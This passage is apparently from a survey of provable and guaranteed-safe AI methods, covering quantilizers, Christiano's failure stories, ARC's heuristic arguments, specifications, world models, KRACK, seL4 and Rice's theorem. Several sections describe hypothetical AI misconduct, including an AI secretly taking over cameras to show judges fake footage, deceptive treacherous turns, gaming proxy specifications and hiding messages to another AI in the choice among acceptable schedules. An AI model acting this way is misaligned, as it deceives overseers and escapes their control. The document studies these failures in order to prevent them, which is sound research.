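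Soares and Fallenstein want to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it, which is a looser demand than a complete proof. Chess programmers gained this kind of understanding in 1950, when Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could complete that search, but programmers could use the description to judge whether their shortcuts made sense. Soares and Fallenstein add that even a highly reliable design won't do good unless it pursues suitable goals. Their demand fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that designers must verify what a system is trying to do, and it is much weaker than the guarantees about outcomes that Tegmark and Omohundro later proposed.

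### Choosing among trusted actions

A *quantilizer* has a guarantee about harm that designers can derive in a few lines without specifying the harm. Jessica Taylor devised it while a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. The design starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions humans would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by their score on the objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. With q = 1 the system imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it comes close to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

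Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Because the quantilizer keeps a slice with total probability q and scales it up to 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does and the objective ignores, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

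expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

The designers don't need to know what c is, so the bound covers every kind of harm they left out of the objective. Suppose people carrying boxes across a room break the vase once in 500 trips, always because they cut a corner to save time. A robot that maximises speed will cut the corner on every trip. A quantilizer that picks from the fastest tenth of human trips will break the vase at most once in 50 trips.

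The bound weakens as the system becomes more selective. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices and q is 0.001, the bound is one in a thousand for each use. Over a thousand uses, these bounds add up to 1 and no longer guarantee anything. Even if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster could still be 63 per cent. People making a thousand choices from the trusted distribution would face a risk of only about 0.1 per cent.

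A quantilizer can be riskier when it chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and the trusted distribution picks each of them once in a thousand times, so it produces the whole sequence once in a billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 that chooses each step separately might take all three every time, if each one scores best. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

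The condition that harm is never negative also matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best available guarantee when the objective can underestimate an action's true value by only a limited amount. Without such a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose half of the trusted actions do hidden good worth 1,000 and half do hidden harm worth 1,000. These effects average zero across the trusted distribution, but the top half by score might contain only the harmful actions.

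Carey tested the method on three computer games with deliberately faulty objectives. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers learned from hundreds or thousands of recorded human attempts and beat the maximisers at the real task in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The results support quantilizing over maximising a faulty objective but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

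### Whether anyone has a trusted distribution

A quantilizer inherits any danger in the distribution it starts from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt asking how a good person would accomplish a task. The model might write as someone who only believes himself to be good. With heavier selection, it might produce the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist, because such a plan could score higher than anything a real biologist would write. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from, but still thought an unsafe starting distribution was a bigger problem than the safety lost through selection.

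By the 3/n rule, it takes about three million trials without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the distribution leads to disaster less than once in a million choices. Those trials have to take place under the conditions in which the system will work. Some of that evidence may already exist for human actions, but it is much weaker for a model's imitation of people, or for human actions carried out at a speed and scale no person could manage.

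A quantilizer can also raise the chance of success by at most the same factor of 1/q. If people solve a problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that solves it half the time needs a q of at most two in a billion. Dividing a one-in-a-million risk of disaster by that number gives a bound of 500, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks at which people already succeed much more often than they cause disasters, which probably excludes curing cancer.

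### Ruling out the worst failures

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, separates *benign* failures, in which a system encounters something new and performs badly, from *malign* failures, in which it remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He doubts that developers can eliminate benign failures in every situation, and he doesn't think they need to. He hopes to rule out malign failures even in the worst case, and in 2018 he described three kinds of technique that might help.

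In *adversarial training*, one system searches for inputs that make another fail catastrophically, and developers train the second system on those inputs. But some failures take much longer to find than others. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A tester would then find 16 failures in a day but only 24 in a year, whereas a million copies of the system in use for a year would run into about 44. He suggests letting the searching system alter the other system's internal computations directly, so that it doesn't have to construct a complete situation that would cause the failure.

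*Verification* would show that no input leads to a catastrophe, but it needs a definition of catastrophe. Christiano suggests using the judgement of an overseer, who might be a person working with many AI assistants. A model of that judgement could serve as the specification for a faster system, even if the model were far too slow for everyday use. This avoids writing down what is good, but somebody must then establish that the model is accurate.

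*Transparency* means examining what a system computes as well as what it does. Christiano argues that training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. A competent betrayal would need those parts, so the model must in some sense be checking for a chance to betray even on ordinary training data, where researchers could look for the check. He warns against training the check away, since repeated rounds might remove the failures researchers can understand and leave the ones they can't. He recommends that developers who are unsure of their methods treat the discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

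### Failure stories

Christiano judges a training method by trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story needn't be likely, only consistent with what he knows about the world. If he finds one, he rejects the method rather than patching it, and looks for another that avoids the underlying problem. He also rejects methods that would make an AI too costly to compete with others.

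One method trains an AI to choose plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to human judges. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the judges do and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows the judges fake footage that they like. Christiano concludes that unaided human judgement of predicted footage can't handle the worst case. Instead of adding a rule against camera tampering, he turns to methods in which AI assistants point out consequences that the judges would miss.

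Those methods have a failure story too. The AI may learn facts that no camera shows, such as what code a distant computer is running, through a process too large for the assistants to reconstruct. The assistants then couldn't warn anyone about a plan that depended on those facts. A third proposal is to search for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's first story against it involved an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. He found the story inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. A more modest version of the story avoided this problem, and the proposal still needed work.

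In this method, an imagined failure works like a counterexample in mathematics. It refutes a general claim about a design, and the researcher then looks for a better claim instead of adding an exception for that case. One plausible failure story is enough to reject a design, so the researcher doesn't need a complete list. Approving a design is harder, because the absence of a story may only mean that nobody has thought of one. Yudkowsky quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. Christiano hopes for convincing arguments backed by years of failed attempts to find a failure story, but he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, and he expects experiments to reveal further problems. When he described the method, he put the chance of finding a strategy that survives it at 25 to 50 per cent.

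### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop a calculation that would give more assurance than the absence of a story about how a system could fail. Its central idea is the *heuristic argument*, which works from a system's structure as a proof does, but can assume things such as independence until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network fails only if three internal quantities are all unusually high, and its weights imply that each is high one time in a thousand. Assuming independence gives an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, although nobody has ever seen a failure. If someone then notices that two of the quantities always rise together, the estimate increases to one in a million.

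ARC wants estimates that are *mechanistic*, meaning that they never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. One of its researchers gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 520 numbers in a sample of 1,000 do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the share is half and that the result for one number is no evidence about the others. The sample then changes the count for only those 1,000 numbers out of about a billion, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50 per cent, which is much closer to the truth. The distinction matters most for an AI that behaves well only in tests.

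The researcher describes a change of direction at ARC over about fifteen months. ARC now works from the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling when the weights are random. Its best result so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, a simple kind of neural network. The method calculates statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than running it on random inputs. This is progress on the mathematics, but the result applies to an average over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights are far from random.

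To deal with trained networks, ARC would have to identify the structure that training adds and feed it to the estimator. It plans to watch the structure form during training, because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Estimating behaviour on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, is now a set of definite technical problems that ARC has barely started on. ARC also hoped to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture.

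If ARC's methods worked, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. They would still need a mathematical function to score the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The researcher considers this function the most neglected part of ARC's work. A function that only identifies catastrophes would be much less demanding than one that describes everything people value, but somebody would still have to write it or find a way for an AI to learn it.

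## What a proof leaves out: the specification and the model of the world

ARC still lacks a scoring function, which advocates of proof call a safety specification. A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if the specification permits it or the world differs from the world model.

### No agreed definition of harm

To prove that an AI never harms anyone, designers would need mathematical definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing proposals, some of them by their co-author Joe Halpern, but accept that neither term is easy to formalise in general.

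The obvious definition of a harmful act, one that leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, fails when something else would soon have caused the same injury. If an AI gives a patient a fatal dose a minute before a faulty pump would have done the same, the patient is hardly worse off, yet the AI killed them. The definition also depends on what "otherwise" means. A medical AI that withholds a cheap cure leaves the patient no worse off than if it had been switched off, but much worse off than if a competent doctor had been on duty. Designers can pick one comparison, as ARIA's sample specification does, but reasonable people will pick different ones.

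Conversation is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

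They could also use a proxy for harm, such as hospital admissions, but an AI under pressure to cut costs might keep admissions low by making hospitals harder to reach. The upper limit on the framework's specifications doesn't remove this problem, because the AI still has a reason to look for the cheapest plan that passes. Suppose a million plans pass, and a thousand of them do harm that the specification misses. A plan picked at random has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, but if the harmful plans save money by doing that harm, the cheapest plan is probably one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system optimises strongly.

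Designers could also try to learn the specification from human choices, but most kinds of data fit more than one specification, however much is collected. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and watching them climb the stairs more times won't settle which. The learned specification is also usually a neural network that nobody can read, so designers lose one of the main advantages of writing a specification down.

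### Specifications that ask for less

Advocates of proof reply that most tasks don't need a general definition of harm. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that designers will usually specify which states a particular system must avoid and, separately, what it should achieve. The operators of a power grid, for example, can state its voltage and frequency limits without defining harm. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, which are among the most widely used AI systems, because natural language is too open a domain.

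A specification can also be *conservative*, meaning that meeting it is enough for safety but not necessary. "The robot never enters a room containing a vase" is conservative, because a careful robot could cross the room without breaking anything. This rule is much easier to check than "the robot breaks nothing of value", but it makes the robot less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a far stricter example, an AI with no incentive to influence the outside world or even to find out about it. Such an AI could not do most jobs.

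Whether a conservative rule is enough for safety still depends on how the world works. Even while following its rule, a robot that slams a door may shake a vase off a shelf in the next room. But designers can guard against such mistakes more easily than against mistakes in a definition of harm, because they can widen the forbidden region until they are comfortable, as long as they can accept the lost usefulness.

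Another, weaker requirement is that the system can still be rescued. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller, which has not been proved safe, with a simple backup that has. A checker allows the advanced controller's action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 8 metres per second. The backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to stop. The controllers choose an action every 0.2 seconds. If the advanced controller keeps its speed, the car will be 8.4 metres from the wall at the next decision, which still leaves room to stop, so the checker allows it. Another step at that speed would leave only 6.8 metres, so the checker blocks it and the backup brakes, stopping the car 40 centimetres short of the wall.

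The checker needs no model of how the advanced controller works and has to predict its behavior only a step or two ahead. But it needs a backup that works from every state it allows, and a state in which the system can safely rest. A car can reach such a state by stopping, but an AI that has already published a dangerous document cannot take it back.

An answer that satisfies the specification can also carry a hidden message. Suppose an AI draws up delivery schedules and 1,024 (2¹⁰) of them would be acceptable. The AI can send 10 bits by choosing among them. A hundred such choices could send 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. Designers might make this possible by asking for the cheapest schedule and breaking ties alphabetically. The AI can then only answer or decline, so it sends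 at most one bit each time. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this condition. Scheduling might, but there is no single correct way to write a report.

Narrow specifications work best when they protect a particular thing. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program will never damage any database server on the internet. Some sequence of ordinary-looking requests may trigger an undiscovered flaw, so the specification would have to describe all such flaws in every server the program could reach. Proving that one server withstands every sequence of requests is a much better-defined task. Omohundro has said he aims to make infrastructure safe against attack by AI in this way. This approach does not address what an AI might do to things nobody has protected, including people.

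### A Wi-Fi protocol that researchers had proved secure

Even a short specification written by experts for a well-understood task can leave out something important. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a *four-way handshake*, to get a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005. Nobody found a weakness in it for 14 years, until Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed in 2017 how to break it with an attack that became known as KRACK.

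The handshake works roughly as follows:

1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone replies with a random number of its own, and both sides compute the session key from these numbers and a secret they already share.
3. The router confirms that it has the key.
4. The phone acknowledges this and *installs* the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it and sets its packet counter to the starting value.

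Radio messages often get lost, so the router sends the third message again if it doesn't receive the fourth. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker positioned between the router and the phone can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset is dangerous because the phone combines each packet with a stream of bits K that depends on the key and the counter. If the counter repeats, so does the stream. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Two packets P₁ and P₂ encrypted with the same stream become

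C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The stream has cancelled out, so an attacker who can guess the first packet, which is often possible with routine network traffic, can work out the second without learning the key.

Vanhoef explains that the attack doesn't contradict the proof. The proof showed that the session key stays private and that each side really is talking to the other, and both remain true during the attack. But it did not model when a device should install the key, so it could not rule out installing it twice. Other researchers had separately proved the encryption method secure as long as the counter never repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake met that condition.

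Actual devices also differed from the standard. Windows and Apple's iOS violated it by ignoring a repeated third message, which protected them against this version of the attack. Some Android and Linux devices fared much worse than the standard would suggest, because a bug made them install an all-zero key. The bug apparently came from a remark in the standard advising programmers to clear the key from memory after installing it.

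Later work gives some support to both sides of the argument over patching. Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens proposed countermeasures, then found new attacks that got around them. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), they concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and that formal modelling would help. Researchers have since built a more detailed model that includes the handshake, the encryption and the possibility of a repeated counter. The attacks appear in the model when it has no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that adding certain countermeasures rules out those attacks and a much larger class besides. They produced this better proof only after thinking like an attacker had shown what the model needed to include.

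### When the world differs from the model

A small error in the model can matter a great deal. The proof about the drifting system assumed that each step goes towards the hazard with probability 0.25. If the true probability is p, and p is below one half, the chance of ever reaching a hazard ten steps away is

(p/(1 − p))¹⁰

| True chance of a step towards the hazard | Chance of ever reaching it |
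|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 59,049 |
| 0.35 | 1 in 488 |
| 0.40 | 1 in 58 |
| 0.45 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.50 | certain |

If the true figure is 0.4, the system is about a thousand times more dangerous than the proof implies. Checking the proof would not reveal the error, because every line is still correct for the system it describes.

Observing the system might reveal that the model is wrong. Among the runs that reach the hazard when p is 0.4, about 60 per cent of steps go towards it, and reaching it takes 50 steps on average. After 20 steps, such a run would typically have taken 12 towards the hazard, where the model predicts five. If the model were right, 12 or more would occur in fewer than one in a thousand runs. Comparing events with predictions would therefore give good grounds for a monitor to intervene while the system was still several steps from the hazard. This is a strong argument for the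 runtime monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, at least where danger builds up gradually, but a monitor can't help if the first sign of the error is the accident.

Under the framework's formula for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, assurance also falls as tasks get longer. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (ε) of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model has only 37 per cent assurance after 10,000 steps (n). Keeping 99 per cent assurance over the same number of steps would require an ε of about one in a million. The formula is pessimistic in one way, because it treats every error in the model as a disaster, although many would be harmless. Its accuracy also depends on the estimate of ε, which the proof cannot supply.

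If the designers estimate ε by counting, then by the 3/n rule they need about three million steps without an error in the model to show that ε is below one in a million. A tester with no proof who wanted the same 99 per cent assurance over 10,000 steps would also need about three million clean steps, so by this reckoning the proof does not reduce the testing needed.

Proof becomes worthwhile when the model has other support. The physics of braking, for example, is already known, so designers don't have to crash cars to establish it. They can also reuse a model. When the software changes, testing has to start over, but designers can verify the new version against the old model. Dalrymple and colleagues count spreading the work of modeling across versions among the benefits of their approach. But a new version may take the system into situations where nobody has checked the model, so designers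 need to know where their evidence for it came from.

### Dickson's five objections

The most detailed case against the world model comes from Andrew Dickson, one of the two critics whom Ammann set out to answer. Dickson argues that five limitations will prevent formal verification from giving strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term:

1. Proofs are about symbols, so in the physical world they will at best cover rough approximations of what a system does, over short periods.
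2. The most serious threats are too complex to model.
3. Nobody can measure the world in enough detail to give a precise model its starting point.
4. AI will not help much with modelling until it is already superintelligent, which would be too late.
5. A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one it describes, so people would need intensive and continuous inspections.

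Dickson illustrates the first objection with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for internal faults, but the check did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of the missions have failed. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

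Omohundro responds with the example of bridges. The world has about five million of them, and many have stood for centuries. Engineers design them with equations and tables of material properties, and they know where those equations stop applying. They can be far more confident in their designs than a rough, short-term approximation would allow. This is a good answer to the objection as Dickson states it, but it works less well for the threat Omohundro cares about most, a capable adversary. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that satisfies every written rule and exploits whatever the rules omit. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants stricter models for that reason.

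Part of the disagreement is over how much the advocates promised. Dickson writes that they expect failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe, a commenter, replies that the framework requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. He is right about the framework, although Tegmark and Omohundro did write in an earlier paper of AI that could never do certain things. Dickson answers that against an adversary only a bound very close to zero would be useful. The arithmetic supports him, since someone who makes 69 independent attempts to misuse a machine, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

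#### How much a model has to include

The objection about starting conditions is the weakest of the five. Dickson points out that a years-long project at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody will soon have a complete description of a person to put into a simulation. But a safety proof seldom needs to predict exactly what will happen. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Its total energy is

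E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Energy is conserved, and the term with v cannot be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the weight will never be more than 20 centimetres from rest. Nobody has to know where it started or simulate its motion, and friction would only strengthen the result.

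Ammann calls a model of this kind a *sound over-approximation*. It allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. For example, it might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. When measurements are uncertain, the guarantee is weaker but still holds. If the sensor readings don't show whether the drifting system starts ten steps from the hazard or eight, designers can assume eight, and the bound becomes 1 in 6,561.

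It is hard to find a model whose bounds are loose enough to be true but tight enough to be useful. If designers can say only that the chance of a step towards the hazard is at most one half, their model is sound but proves nothing. One commenter on Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible for the systems at issue. Another asked how anyone could construct one of human psychology. Ammann's own example of a good simplified model comes from a table-tennis robot, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. As she notes, that model has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that simple models can work well but not that anyone can prove how well.

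Runtime monitoring is useful even when designers have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model of the world being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The first of these commenters was therefore wrong to think that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

Omohundro also argues that physics already provides complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Even if it does, designers can't calculate the behaviour of a crowd or a cell from those laws. They use simplified models suited to each problem, usually fitted to experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues include models derived from fundamental physics among their highest levels of safety, but describe the computation required as immense.

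#### The machine that makes DNA

Dickson's main example of a threat too complex to model is a machine that synthesises DNA. The framework paper suggests that an AI could verify that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a conservative bound. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

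Omohundro replies that the manufacturer could prove something much simpler, that the machine makes only sequences a public authority has judged safe and cryptographically signed. This reply succeeds because the property concerns digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, not biology. But the proof doesn't show that the signed sequences are safe, so the machine is only as safe as the authority's judgement.

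Ammann keeps the biological example but asks a narrower question. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would model each of its proteins together with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, that would take 90,000 small simulations instead of one impossibly large one. The test is conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for using it is beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss harm by other routes, including one Dickson had already mentioned, in which somebody inserts the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Her reply refutes the claim that a simulation of the whole body is necessary, but her test would show only that a virus can't enter cells, not that a sequence is harmless.

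The objection holds for misinformation, another of Dickson's examples. A chatbot's designers cannot know where a user will post its answer or who will read it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context. In expressing doubts about chatbots, Ammann effectively agrees.

#### Help from AI, and the identity of the machine

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but sees little sign that it will produce the models. People have already put millions of hours of expert work into physics and biology, and he doubts that adding many AI experts would be disruptive. He underrates the change, because several orders of magnitude more expert work would be more than any science has ever received. Ammann expects AI to work as an assistant that proposes parts of a model and looks for surprising consequences, while people remain able to audit the result. Omohundro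 reported in 2024 that several specialists expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, and it now does. This is little evidence that AI can build good models, because errors in a model can only be found with evidence from the world, not with the software that checks proofs.

The last objection is that it is hard to confirm that a proof matches a physical object. A buyer cannot see whether a machine's wiring matches the design in the proof, and someone using an AI over the internet cannot see the machine at all. Ammann would use cryptographic methods to tie each proof to a particular system, but she agrees that people must then be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Dickson is therefore right that nobody can check a proof about a physical system by reasoning alone, but the need for inspection doesn't defeat the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues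 compare their certificates to the verification that made several nuclear treaties possible, and countries accepted those treaties even though checking compliance took continuing work.

#### Whether a model makes assumptions explicit

All these replies rely on the argument that every safety method rests on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues go further, writing that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then it is presumably impossible to ensure that the system meets it at all. That goes too far, because doctors knew from trials that some drugs were safe enough to prescribe long before anyone could model how they worked.

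They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate and reliable plans against humanity would show that accurate enough models are possible. But the defender's model has to include every route an attacker could take, and an attacker needs to model only one that works. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model.

KRACK exposes a further weakness in the argument, which is that a model makes explicit only the assumptions its authors write into it. The researchers who proved the handshake secure never wrote down that a device installs each key only once, because their model did not include key installation. Readers could inspect every stated assumption and still not notice the missing one. Formal models do make it easier for outsiders to challenge stated assumptions, which is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has listed, but finding an unstated assumption takes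 the same imagination as finding a new failure mode.

### Verified software in use

The best-known verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small central part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Ammann cites it as one of the main successes of the past decade or so. In 2009, its developers completed the original proof that about 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a mathematical specification of the kernel requires, for every possible input. This rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of code, and took some 20 person-years, nearly half of them spent on reusable tools and methods.

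The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a class of attacks called Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves traces in a fast memory called the cache. An attacker can detect those traces by timing memory reads, and so recover another program's secrets.

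The proofs about seL4 cover the values that a program can read and write, not the time it takes to read them. The theorems therefore remained true after Spectre, but they covered less than a user might have assumed. Yudkowsky's password program has the same gap, but in Spectre's case the gap was in the processor, where the kernel's developers could not simply rewrite the code.

Other attacks make hardware violate its specification. In Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring cells it has no permission to change. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by such physical means. They propose extending verification down to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory and processors that come with proofs based on physics and reliably reveal tampering. This would move the unproved assumptions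 to a lower level, where they may be fewer and better tested.

In work published in 2015, researchers formally verified parts of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, using a model that included moving aircraft. They assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults. Engineers then used simulations to further examine many of the problems that the formal analysis uncovered. Although nobody could offer a guarantee about the whole flight, the proof was useful because it directed the tests to the cases that mattered.

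*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such guarantees hold in practice. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another even when messages are lost. The study looked for bugs in three leading systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading and testing the code, and found 16. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and others invalidated the guarantee itself. The bugs arose where assumptions that the verified parts relied on were false, which suggests that the proofs were sound under those assumptions.

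MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list three places to look for problems: the boundary with unverified software, such as the operating system that sends the messages; the verification tools and how people use them; and the specification, which may require too much or too little. One example in the notes is whether a specification requires the system to carry out each request at most once. If it does not, a bank's server could take the same payment twice when a customer's computer resends a request, and the proof would still hold.

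These findings count against Ammann's statement that one of DARPA's programmes had shown the feasibility of eliminating "all exploitable bugs". They do not discredit verification itself, because 16 bugs is a small number for three complex systems, and the study did not measure how many bugs similar systems without proofs would have. The MIT notes advise testing the specification and trying many unexpected inputs at the boundaries. Engineers who follow this advice still have to search for failures nobody has listed, but they can concentrate on a much smaller part of the system.

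## Whether the proofs can be produced

Engineers who have a sound specification and an accurate world model still need a proof, and sceptics doubt for two reasons that they will get one. Some cite theorems about questions that no procedure can settle, which would hold however much money and computing power people had. Others point to the work required, such as the 20 person-years that went into proving seL4 correct. The theorems rule out less than their titles suggest, and AI has recently made proofs about software far less work to produce. Proofs about what a trained neural network will do have advanced much less.

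### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program G that takes any program's code and uses H to predict whether that program stops when run on its own code. If H predicts that it stops, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. When G runs on its own code, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

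Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Let "opening the safe" stand for any forbidden action. For any program M and input w, someone can write a new program

r = run M on w without touching the safe; if M stops, open the safe

This program opens the safe exactly when M stops on w. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it opens the safe would therefore also settle whether every program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. To prove the theorem for another property, replace "open the safe" with the behaviour of some program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing already has it, use the opposite property instead.)

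*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but a proof of its safety would also prove the conjecture.

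The standard reply is that Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must classify every program correctly, while designers can choose programs that are easy to classify. For example, a gatekeeper could reject any program whose code contains the command to open the safe or could create new code. It can check this in one pass through the code. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because it covers only what programs do, not how they are written. The gatekeeper would reject some harmless programs, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but it would never accept a program that opens the safe.

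Engineers already design some systems to make proofs easier. The developers of seL4 kept the kernel small and wrote it with the proof in mind. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a similar approach for data centres that run AI models, with a minimal set of purpose-built features and formal methods for the most critical parts. These centres would have limited connectivity and software that operators cannot change, so RAND recommends them for uses like national security and not for general service.

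Designers have less choice about a trained neural network, because training sets its internal numbers. Rice's theorem still doesn't apply to a single run of an ordinary network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. In principle, somebody could try every input, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. The theorem becomes relevant again when an AI agent can write and run programs, unless something checks each program before it runs.

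### What the newer theorems rule out

Several recent papers apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI safety. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper with two lists, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden ones. Every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem shows what such evidence can achieve for three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every program that breaks it? | Can evidence clear every program that obeys it? |
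|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever opens the safe, running it for long enough will reveal this. But a program that has kept a customer waiting might answer at the next step, so no finite record of its behaviour can show that it will never answer. Checking whether a program keeps a secret is difficult for a similar reason. If one version of a report has more entries than the other, an observer cannot tell whether the shorter one is finished or just slow.

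Longer lists of permitted programs still have gaps. Any list that takes n bits to write down and contains no mistakes leaves out some acceptable program of about n bits. Limiting how long programs may run makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must then run for almost the whole limit on some programs. If the limit is a year, checking some programs will take about a year.

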